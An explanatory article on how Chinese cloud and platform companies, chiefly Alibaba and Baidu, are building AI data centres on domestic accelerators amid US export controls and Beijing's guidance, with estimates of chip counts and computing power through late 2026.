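# Chinese cloud and platform companies' AI data centres built on domestic chips

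## Background: the companies, the chips and the trade rules

China's large internet and cloud companies run their AI services on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Until recently, most came from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese buyers, and since 2025 the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of those still allowed. The companies have responded by filling data centres with domestic chips, meaning accelerators designed by a Chinese company, even if a foreign factory made some of the silicon or memory. Outsiders know about these sites mainly from company announcements, press reports with unnamed sources and estimates based on satellite images, and these sources are not equally reliable.

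### The companies and their roles

The main buyers are platform companies, which are large internet firms that run consumer services and usually a cloud business that rents out computing power. Alibaba owns the shopping site Taobao and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of models. ByteDance owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a big games business, Baidu began as a search engine, and Meituan delivers food.

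Huawei makes phones and network equipment. It also designs the Ascend series of accelerators and rents them out through its own cloud, so it both supplies the platform companies and competes with them. The sector also includes specialist AI labs without a large consumer business behind them, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu (maker of GLM).

Up to four parties can be involved in one rack of chips. A designer develops the chip and has a factory make it, an owner buys it, a landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling, and a lab runs its models on it. Alibaba can fill all four roles. Its subsidiary T-Head designs accelerators, Alibaba Cloud buys and houses them, and the Qwen team trains models on them.

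Bridge Data Centres developed a site in Johor, Malaysia, with a planned capacity of 110 megawatts and ByteDance as its main tenant, according to *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货*, an essay by AI钦天监 (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. According to press reports in March 2026, ByteDance was also working with a firm called Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the country. American rules let Chinese companies rent such chips through the cloud but not own and operate them, as McGuire explained in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. ByteDance could therefore use the B200 chips only if another firm owned them.

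Adding up announcements from chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs can count the same hardware more than once. Huawei may count a chip as shipped, a cloud company may count it as installed, and a lab may count it as part of its training cluster.

### Training, inference and the counting of chips

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage in making a model, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of words). Thousands of accelerators work in step on a single calculation and constantly exchange results, so a slow link or a failed chip can hold up all the others. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A fairly small group of chips can serve one copy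 of a model, so a company can spread its inference over many sites and several makes of chip. For inference, how fast a chip reads its memory often matters more than how fast it multiplies.

Companies often give the size of a site in megawatts. The relevant figure is IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. If a campus draws 130 megawatts from the grid and 30 go to pumps, fans and losses, it has 100 megawatts of IT power.

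Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is of little use. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100 of 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but the numbers less precise. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Ten thousand chips rated at 1,000 trillion each therefore come to 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or roughly 5,050 H100 equivalents (H100e).

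The H100e figure measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed and omits much of what makes a cluster useful, including memory. The Nvidia H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, but it counts as one H100e because its arithmetic speed is the same. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory faster than an H100 does and is better at inference than that figure implies.

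Huawei also trails Nvidia in networking and software. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a July 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Huawei's custom link between chips reached less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. The article also reports that developers complained of crashes and poor documentation in CANN, Huawei's programming system, which appeared in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei sent teams of engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek move their training code to CANN.

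At 16-bit precision, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a rated speed of 752 trillion operations per second, or 76% of the H100's 989 trillion. But Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by DeepSeek.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that decides which exports need a licence. On 7 October 2022 it issued rules on advanced computing chips and on supercomputers and chipmaking in China (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to McGuire, the rules put AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100 off limits. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the aim was to "choke off China's access to the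 future of AI".

Nvidia sold two chips, the A800 and H800, that it had modified to stay within the US export limits. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 of them, with confirmed sales to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits and stopped those sales too. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has lower arithmetic performance than either chip.

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. This change drew less notice than others from the same period but mattered as much for the platform companies. It covers a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for example. BIS restated the rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

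In December 2024 the United States targeted the inputs to Chinese chips by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor and feeds it data, and adding 140 entities to its trade blacklist. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The compliance firm Kharon interpreted the three guidance documents issued with that announcement as a narrower effort to limit China's access.

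In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which froze existing orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher calls this a quiet reversal after just three months.

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire puts the H200 at more than six times the H20's processing power and calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had cleared for China. Trump had declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for the Chinese market. Both decisions seem inconsistent with earlier practice. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that governments used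 to adjust export controls in response to threats or technical change, not to gain leverage in negotiations.

The legal text followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a "presumption of denial", under which the bureau refuses nearly every application, to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. Nvidia's B200 scores 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so it does not qualify.

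Several conditions come with the easier review:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that American orders will not wait and that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples there before export.
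- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other countries.

The volume cap depends on American demand for a chip that American buyers are replacing with newer ones, so it will not rise much further. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Alibaba could therefore apply for H200s in Hangzhou but was unlikely to get them for its data centre in Malaysia.

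On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, adds that the "very small quantity" Kessler described covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had spent recent months pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

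The most recent change concerns Chinese companies' ability to use data centres in other countries to rent chips they could not buy. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted "mixed signals" from Washington, as Congress was increasingly interested in restricting this practice while the executive was reopening H200 sales. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the public attention on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. By July several bills were before Congress, including a Remote Access Security Act listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

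The administration acted first. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), carries the date of 15 November and states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the text, sets out how it works:

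- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that operators have linked to work as one.
- The control follows the chips after export. An operator abroad that later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence too.
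- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips now also need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless they go to qualifying American-owned users.

About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach the threshold, as do 333 B200s. The reported plan for 36,000 B200s in Malaysia is about 100 times the threshold. Clusters small enough to need no licence are big enough for a small team's experiments but far too small to train a leading model.

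The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also made it harder for a foreign chip factory to show that a design from an unapproved customer is not a controlled data-centre chip. That reduces access to overseas factories for Chinese designers, who already depend on limited production at home. Details may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal open to dispute.

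### Beijing's rules and instructions

China's half of the story is harder to document, since much of the policy reaches companies as instructions that the government does not publish.

The Chinese government's publications on AI computing are mostly plans. A national AI plan of 2017 named hardware as one of the country's weak points, and Blablová and Rahman describe the investment funds and subsidies that followed. A 2022 plan set out the National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing across regions as a grid pools electricity. *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the network's target as more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). Neither plan names any accelerator that private companies are forbidden to buy.

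Chinese regulators also took public action against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In September the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, but neither action banned the purchase of Nvidia's chips.

The instructions that affected buyers are known only through press reports. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government-related work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. In October the newspaper reported stricter customs checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. In November Reuters,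 citing unnamed sources, reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. The guidance required projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on those further along case by case.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this, but the sales figures are only limited evidence. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a newsletter post from August 2025, notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter. But that quarter ran from late April to late July, and for nearly all of it the American licence requirement was enough to stop sales. The forecast for the following quarter is better evidence, because Nvidia still told investors to assume no H20 sales in China even though Washington had relented by then.

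The restriction became more definite with the H200. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) describes Beijing as loosening an import block. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States is "understood" to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, though this figure has not been announced, and that most of the chips must stay outside the mainland. In practice that means Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware says lacks the electricity to run them. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover chips that never reach the mainland.

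### What a company can choose from

By December 2026 the two governments' rules left a Chinese platform company with these options:

| Option | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips in China | Some risk of US penalties for using Huawei chips | Officials encourage it, and reportedly require it in state-funded sites |
| Nvidia H200 in China | Case-by-case licence, with a volume cap | Case-by-case import licence; reportedly barred from new state-funded sites |
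| Nvidia Blackwell chips in China | Presumption of denial | Does not arise while Washington refuses |
| American chips in the company's own site abroad | Presumption of denial | Outside the import rules |
| American chips rented abroad | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP since 19 November | Outside the import rules |

The risk in the first row is based on Blablová and Rahman, who wrote in 2025 that American controls "effectively blacklist" Chinese AI hardware worldwide. This is a smaller concern for a company that sells mainly inside China than for one with large American interests, such as ByteDance.

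Frequent changes to the rules also affect which chips companies choose. Between April and August 2025, Washington froze sales of the H20 and then allowed them again, and Chinese officials then told companies to avoid the chip. Planning a data centre takes longer than that, so a company that designs a hall around Nvidia's cabling, cooling and software can lose its supply to a decision in Washington or Beijing. If it designs around Ascend chips instead, it has to pay once to rewrite its software, and after that the main doubt is whether the factory can deliver. Having paid for the rewrite, the company has less reason to return to Nvidia when the rules relax.

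Companies first adapted by splitting the work. Blablová and Rahman report that in 2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, where software problems do the most harm. The November rule may change this split. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, forecasts that Chinese labs may train at home and run inference overseas. Domestic chips would then have to do more of the training, which is the harder job. This second-hand forecast was made two weeks after the rule took effect.

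Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and in May 2025 Huang put its share at 50%. AI钦天监 reported in October 2026 that the brokerage Bernstein forecasts that Huawei may take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and that Nvidia's share will fall to about 8%. The forecast does not show how much computing Chinese companies use or where it comes from, since a chip that Tencent rents in Malaysia is not a sale in China. AI钦天监 also points out that labs want to know when the chips for their next training run will arrive, and market share only shows who sells most of the available chips.

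### Do the controls hold China back?

McGuire argues that they do. The best American chips in late 2025 had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best, and the two companies' published roadmaps imply a factor of seventeen by the second half of 2027. Huawei's chips planned for 2026 even had a lower TPP than the 910C it was already selling. Huawei says it will make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of them. But even if its output is twice the highest public estimates, McGuire calculates that it would have only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The amount of computation used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. On this view, Huawei's rise is an expected result of closing the Chinese market to American chips and doesn't justify reopening it.

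McGuire also estimated that if reopening brought China three million H200s in 2026, they would give the country more computing power than it could otherwise make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, that would be 750,000 chips each. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, then the largest data centre in operation, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

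Nothing like that happened in the first half of 2026, and part of the reason bears on McGuire's argument. McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips, reasoning that any American chip would help companies so short of computing. Washington then offered a better chip. Beijing restricted that one too, first by blocking it and then by requiring import licences, and reportedly kept most of the allowance off the mainland. It would have had little reason to do this if it were only bargaining. Its behaviour fits better with a willingness to accept a shortage for some years so that domestic chipmakers have customers. McGuire's figures on performance and output may still be right, but they describe the policy's drawbacks and do not show that Beijing is unwilling to accept them.

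The opposing argument is that controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. Huang has made it most often. "Without us there, they will obviously have their own alternatives," he said in August 2025, in an interview that Geopolitechs quotes. The Chinese technology outlet Zimubang, quoted in the same post, explained how this would happen, citing a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's AI computing would grow from about 1,037 exaflops in 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, or some 39% a year. If buyers fill that much new capacity with local hardware, and their programmers settle on local software, Nvidia may be unable to regain the market even after Washington relaxes the controls. That same week Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, told an audience that Chinese hardware firms should already be able to "largely overcome" the American limits.

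Both men were selling chips, and Tao's claim looks premature because Chinese buyers still had supply problems a year later. The argument about habits and software has held up better. On 30 September 2026, according to AI钦天监, DeepSeek released a full set of programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, each matching one it had earlier released for Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a leading lab, would have little reason to do that work if it expected to abandon the Ascend chips.

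*Securing the AGI Laurel* questions the measure that both camps use. It estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. By its assessment, China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters of the day and would struggle only when a single training run needed millions of chips. The Chinese total looks too high in hindsight, because it includes 1.9 million H20s and B20s, a related chip, projected for 2024 and 2025, and the H20 sales that the projection relied on stopped in April 2025. Even with a lower total, it still matters whether one lab can get enough chips in one place, and Bernstein's market shares don't show that.

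The companies' orders are perhaps the strongest evidence, because they cost money. According to AI钦天监, several outlets reported in April 2026 that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had paid deposits to secure Huawei's next generation of chips. According to the Financial Times, by the start of October Tencent had also agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle for about $7 billion over five years. The new remote-access rule requires a licence for a deal of that size.

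## Companies that design their own chips: Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba and Baidu can get some of their domestic chips from their own subsidiaries. Alibaba's T-Head designs the Zhenwu accelerators, and Baidu's Kunlunxin designs the Kunlun series. Both parent companies run the chips in their own data centres and rent them to outside customers.

### How self-supply works

T-Head designs a chip and sends the finished design to another company's factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory makes the silicon, which is then packaged with its memory. Alibaba Cloud buys the packaged chips, builds them into servers and installs the servers in data centres. Customers rent the servers or pay for the output of a model that runs on them.

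A company that designs its own chips saves mainly the profit it would otherwise pay to a chip designer such as Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 70% or higher in recent years, so no more than about $3,000 of every $10,000 that customers pay for its chips goes on making them. The company has to pay for the design work instead, which costs the same however many chips it orders. If a generation cost 5 billion yuan to design, the design would add 100,000 yuan to each chip in a run of 50,000, but 10,000 yuan in a run of 500,000. Alibaba plans a new chip every year, so it needs large volumes, and demand from outside customers helps it reach them.

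On a results call in August 2026, Alibaba's managers said they expect AI equipment to pay for itself in about three years, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. The equipment would then return a third of its cost each year, so the company can use those returns to expand its equipment by up to 33% a year. As T-Head's chips replace purchased ones, the managers expect the payback period to shorten to 2.5 years, which would raise the limit to 40%. These figures leave out the cost of replacing old equipment, so the real limits are somewhat lower. Replacement may be slow, though, as the managers said that Nvidia V100 chips bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity.

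Companies that design their own chips no longer depend on Nvidia, but they still need a factory to make the chips. American controls largely shut Chinese designers out of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that it was unclear whether Alibaba works with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026). If it does, T-Head has to compete with other Chinese designers for production capacity that is already short. T-Head also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The industry analyst Ma Jihua named the most advanced lithography machines and chip-layout software as remaining bottlenecks for China in an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, an otherwise upbeat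 article in the state-run Global Times.

### T-Head and the Zhenwu chips

Alibaba set up T-Head in 2018, after buying a small chip designer called C-Sky. T-Head's first well-known products were the Hanguang 800, an inference chip from 2019, and the Yitian 710, a server processor from 2021. In November 2023 it added a controller for solid-state drives.

Alibaba's accelerator for large models was in use well before its formal launch. State television showed the chip in September 2025 in a report on a data centre in Qinghai. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reports that T-Head released the product details on 29 January 2026, under the name Zhenwu 810E, amid rumours of a stock-market listing. According to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had by then installed it in clusters of 10,000, and more than 400 customers had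 used it, including the power company State Grid and the carmaker XPeng. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* gives this early use as the main reason to take the chip seriously, since most new Chinese accelerators launch before they have customers.

Two more generations followed within eight months. The figures in the table are the company's own, as reported by the research firm TrendForce, ChinaTechNews and TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026).

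| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unveiled | 29 January 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Memory | 96 GB (HBM2e) | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Speed of links between chips | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Number formats | Not specified | 32-bit to 4-bit | 32-bit to 4-bit |
| Status in late 2026 | In use | In use | Mass production due in first quarter of 2027 |

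Memory size matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 8 bits each, they take up 2,400 gigabytes. Storing them requires at least 25 of the 810E chips, 17 of the M890 or 12 of the V900, not counting the memory needed for users' requests. When each copy of the model uses fewer chips, less data has to move between them.

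T-Head claims that each generation has three times the performance of the one before, so the V900 should be nine times as fast as the 810E. Between those two chips, memory grew 2.25-fold and link speed 1.7-fold. In its announcements, the company does not explain how it measured performance or give peak arithmetic speeds. Halving the number of bits used to represent each value roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. If T-Head rated the newer chips at 8 or 4 bits and the older one at 16, much of the ninefold gain came from less precise arithmetic.

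Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. It has slightly more memory than the Nvidia B200's maximum of 192 GB, but its links run at two-thirds of the B200's 1,800 GB/s, and it will reach customers about two years later. Myron Xie of SemiAnalysis said that Zhenwu chips still trail leading Western ones in arithmetic, memory and bandwidth, according to *Alibaba unveils AI chip in bid to counter Nvidia* on the trade site Techstrong. ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud намерена всё больше полагаться на ИИ-чипы собственной разработки* (2026) reports that Alibaba admitted in March that its chips were behind Nvidia's and AMD's.

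The V900 seems to be ahead of schedule. In May T-Head planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2027, but has since moved the launch forward by about six months. Wu told investors on 20 August that T-Head's "second-generation" chip, presumably the V900, would tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Designers often have to revise a chip and tape it out again after testing the first samples, and this schedule leaves little time for that.

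T-Head has also been working on the kind of software that made Huawei's chips hard to adopt. In July 2026 it released the code of its Zhenwu programming tools for anyone to use (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). The same month, Alibaba Cloud began renting out M890 supernodes, groups of chips joined by fast links so that software can treat them as one machine.

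### The data centre in Shaoguan

In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the state-owned carrier China Telecom opened a data centre with 10,000 Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, Guangdong province. It is for both training and inference, and Alibaba says it can support models with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Joshi, 2026), a market-research company's summary of a CNBC report. The plan is to expand it to 100,000 chips. China Telecom's involvement may help explain the choice of chip, because Beijing reportedly bars foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding.

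The site is no larger than the clusters Alibaba described in January. Outsiders can learn more from it because it has a named location, a partner and an expansion target that they can check later. The models Alibaba mentioned for the site are much smaller than its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

Without a peak speed for the chips, comparisons with Nvidia's chips can give only a rough estimate of the site's computing power. The M890 did not appear until May, so the first 10,000 chips were probably 810Es. People in the industry told TechNode that the 810E performs about as well as Nvidia's H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e. An earlier report from TrendForce put it above the A800, which counts as about 0.32 H100e. These comparisons may cover memory as well as arithmetic, which would explain why they differ by a factor of two.

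- At the H20's speed, 10,000 chips come to 1,500 H100e.
- At the A800's speed, they come to about 3,200 H100e.

xAI's Colossus site, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s in late 2025, was roughly 90 to 180 times as large. Expanding Shaoguan to 100,000 chips of the same type would bring it to between 15,000 and 32,000 H100e. The expansion will probably use newer chips, and if T-Head's performance claims hold for arithmetic, 90,000 M890s would bring the total to between about 40,000 and 90,000.

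### Shipments and customers

Alibaba had shipped 470,000 T-Head AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That leaves fewer than 190,000 for Alibaba's own models and services. If all 470,000 were comparable with the 810E, they would equal 70,000 to 150,000 H100e. Shaoguan's first 10,000 chips are about 2% of the 470,000 shipped, so most Zhenwu chips are in places that Alibaba has said much less about.

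A later figure of 560,000 chips is harder to date. ChinaTechNews took it from Bloomberg's report on the V900 launch in September, along with a count of more than 400 customers. But Alibaba had passed 650 customers by early August, so the 560,000 may describe an earlier month. Alibaba shipped about 30,000 chips a month after February if the figure dates from May, when T-Head launched the M890, or about 13,000 a month if it dates from September.

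The number of customers is a poor measure of how much the chips are used. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists more than 650 outside customers in over 20 industries, but a customer that rents one server for a week counts the same as one that rents a thousand for a year. The results also combine T-Head and the cloud business into one reporting segment, so investors cannot see what T-Head earns or how much of its income comes from Alibaba.

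A separate listing of T-Head would make that public. In June 2026 Alibaba tripled T-Head's capital, its first injection in more than three years (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*). On 11 November the Chinese financial magazine Caixin reported that Alibaba was preparing to list the unit and that the unit's annual revenue had reached the order of 10 billion yuan, according to DoNews' *AI 云半年进账 1094 亿之后*. Alibaba has not announced a listing.

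### Half a million chips and 20 gigawatts

At its annual cloud conference on 22 September 2026, Alibaba announced that a single cluster could contain up to 500,000 V900 chips, and that Alibaba Cloud would have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032.

The first figure is a design limit. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Jessie Wu, TechNode, 2026) attributes it to the new chips combined with a redesigned network. Alibaba did not name a site or a completion date, and the largest Zhenwu clusters it has described contain 10,000 chips, one-fiftieth of that limit. A full cluster would need nearly as many Zhenwus as the 560,000 figure includes, and at the shipment rates above, T-Head would take between 17 months and more than three years to supply them. T-Head expects its annual shipments to grow substantially, according to *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (TechNode,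 2026), but it has not given a number.

The 20-gigawatt goal covers Alibaba's ordinary servers and its sites abroad as well as its AI chips in China. If half of the power went to accelerators, and each needed two kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, Alibaba would need roughly five million chips, about nine times the Zhenwu total so far. Some could come from companies other than T-Head, but the goal still requires far more chips than Alibaba has shown it can get. Buildings look like less of an obstacle, since managers said in August that Alibaba Cloud could deliver a very large AI data centre in 100 days.

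Less than two months later, on 19 November, Eddie Wu said that computing policies had changed greatly in several regions and that Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt target, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Washington had issued its rule on remote access a few days earlier. Capital spending might also fall somewhat. Wu said Alibaba would invest more actively in domestic computing as T-Head's output grows, with the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

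Wu also said that the "vast majority" of Alibaba's new AI chips will probably come from T-Head after 2027, as Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reported. The best of these chips will go first to Alibaba's own model development and a few close partners. For inference, Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips, including some from other Chinese makers. Outside customers used more than 60% of T-Head's chips in February, and they may have to wait longer for the newest generation under this plan.

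The transition is expected to slow the cloud business's growth. Its revenue grew 53% in the quarter to September, but Wu expects growth of only 30% to 45% in the financial year that begins in April 2027, and a return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter post for investors, attributes the slowdown to the wait for Alibaba's own chips, which it says will not ship in volume until 2027. That is true only of the V900, since Alibaba had already shipped hundreds of thousands of earlier Zhenwus. Growth is more likely to slow because those earlier chips are too weak to replace the foreign ones that Alibaba expected to use abroad. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) also links the outlook for cloud growth to the new American controls.

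### Baidu's Kunlunxin

Baidu started designing accelerators before Alibaba. It announced the first Kunlun chip in 2018, and South Korea's Samsung began mass-producing it in 2020 on a 14-nanometre process. The second generation followed in August 2021 at 7 nanometres, a finer process that fits more circuitry on a chip. Earlier that year Baidu had brought outside investors into its chip business, which became a separate company, Kunlunxin, though Baidu kept control.

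Baidu's best-known claim is about its third-generation chip, the P800. In April 2025 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, told a developer conference that the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, three times as many chips as Shaoguan had a year later. Baidu is the only source for the number, and it did not publish enough detail about the site for outsiders to check it.

Baidu said the cluster could train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at the same time, or let 1,000 customers fine-tune smaller models at once. In the second case, each customer would have an average of 30 chips. In both examples, many jobs share the cluster. This is easier than running a single job across all 30,000 chips, because a fault then stops only one of the jobs.

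In November 2025 Baidu announced plans to release the M100, a chip mainly for inference, in early 2026 and the M300, for both training and inference, in early 2027. It also set a goal of building a single cluster of one million Kunlun chips by 2030, twice the size of Alibaba's proposed V900 cluster and more than 30 times the size of Baidu's 2025 cluster.

Kunlunxin sells hardware to outside buyers as well as supplying Baidu's cloud. In August 2025 Reuters reported that it had won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan for projects of China Mobile, another state-owned carrier. Such a customer owns the servers and has to run them in its own buildings, whereas most of T-Head's outside customers rent chips that Alibaba's engineers maintain. Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026. Reuters still described Baidu as its main customer at the time, and Baidu said Kunlunxin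 would remain its subsidiary after the listing.

### Training as well as inference

Alibaba has good evidence that its chips work for inference. Its managers said in August 2026 that M890 supernodes were already serving paying customers with Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which each have more than two trillion parameters. DoNews reports that these machines are in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia and Zhongwei in Ningxia. Such a service is hard to fake for long because customers notice when it is slow or unreliable.

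Training is more demanding. A common method keeps about 16 bytes of data for every parameter, including the parameter itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. For a model of 2.4 trillion parameters, that is about 38,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 267 M890s. Alibaba's M890 supernode has 128 chips, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, so data would have to pass between supernodes over slower connections. A developer needs thousands of chips to finish training within a few months.

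In September 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba and Baidu had begun training some models on their own chips. Alibaba used its chips for smaller models, and Baidu was experimenting with new versions of its Ernie model on the P800. Both still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced work.

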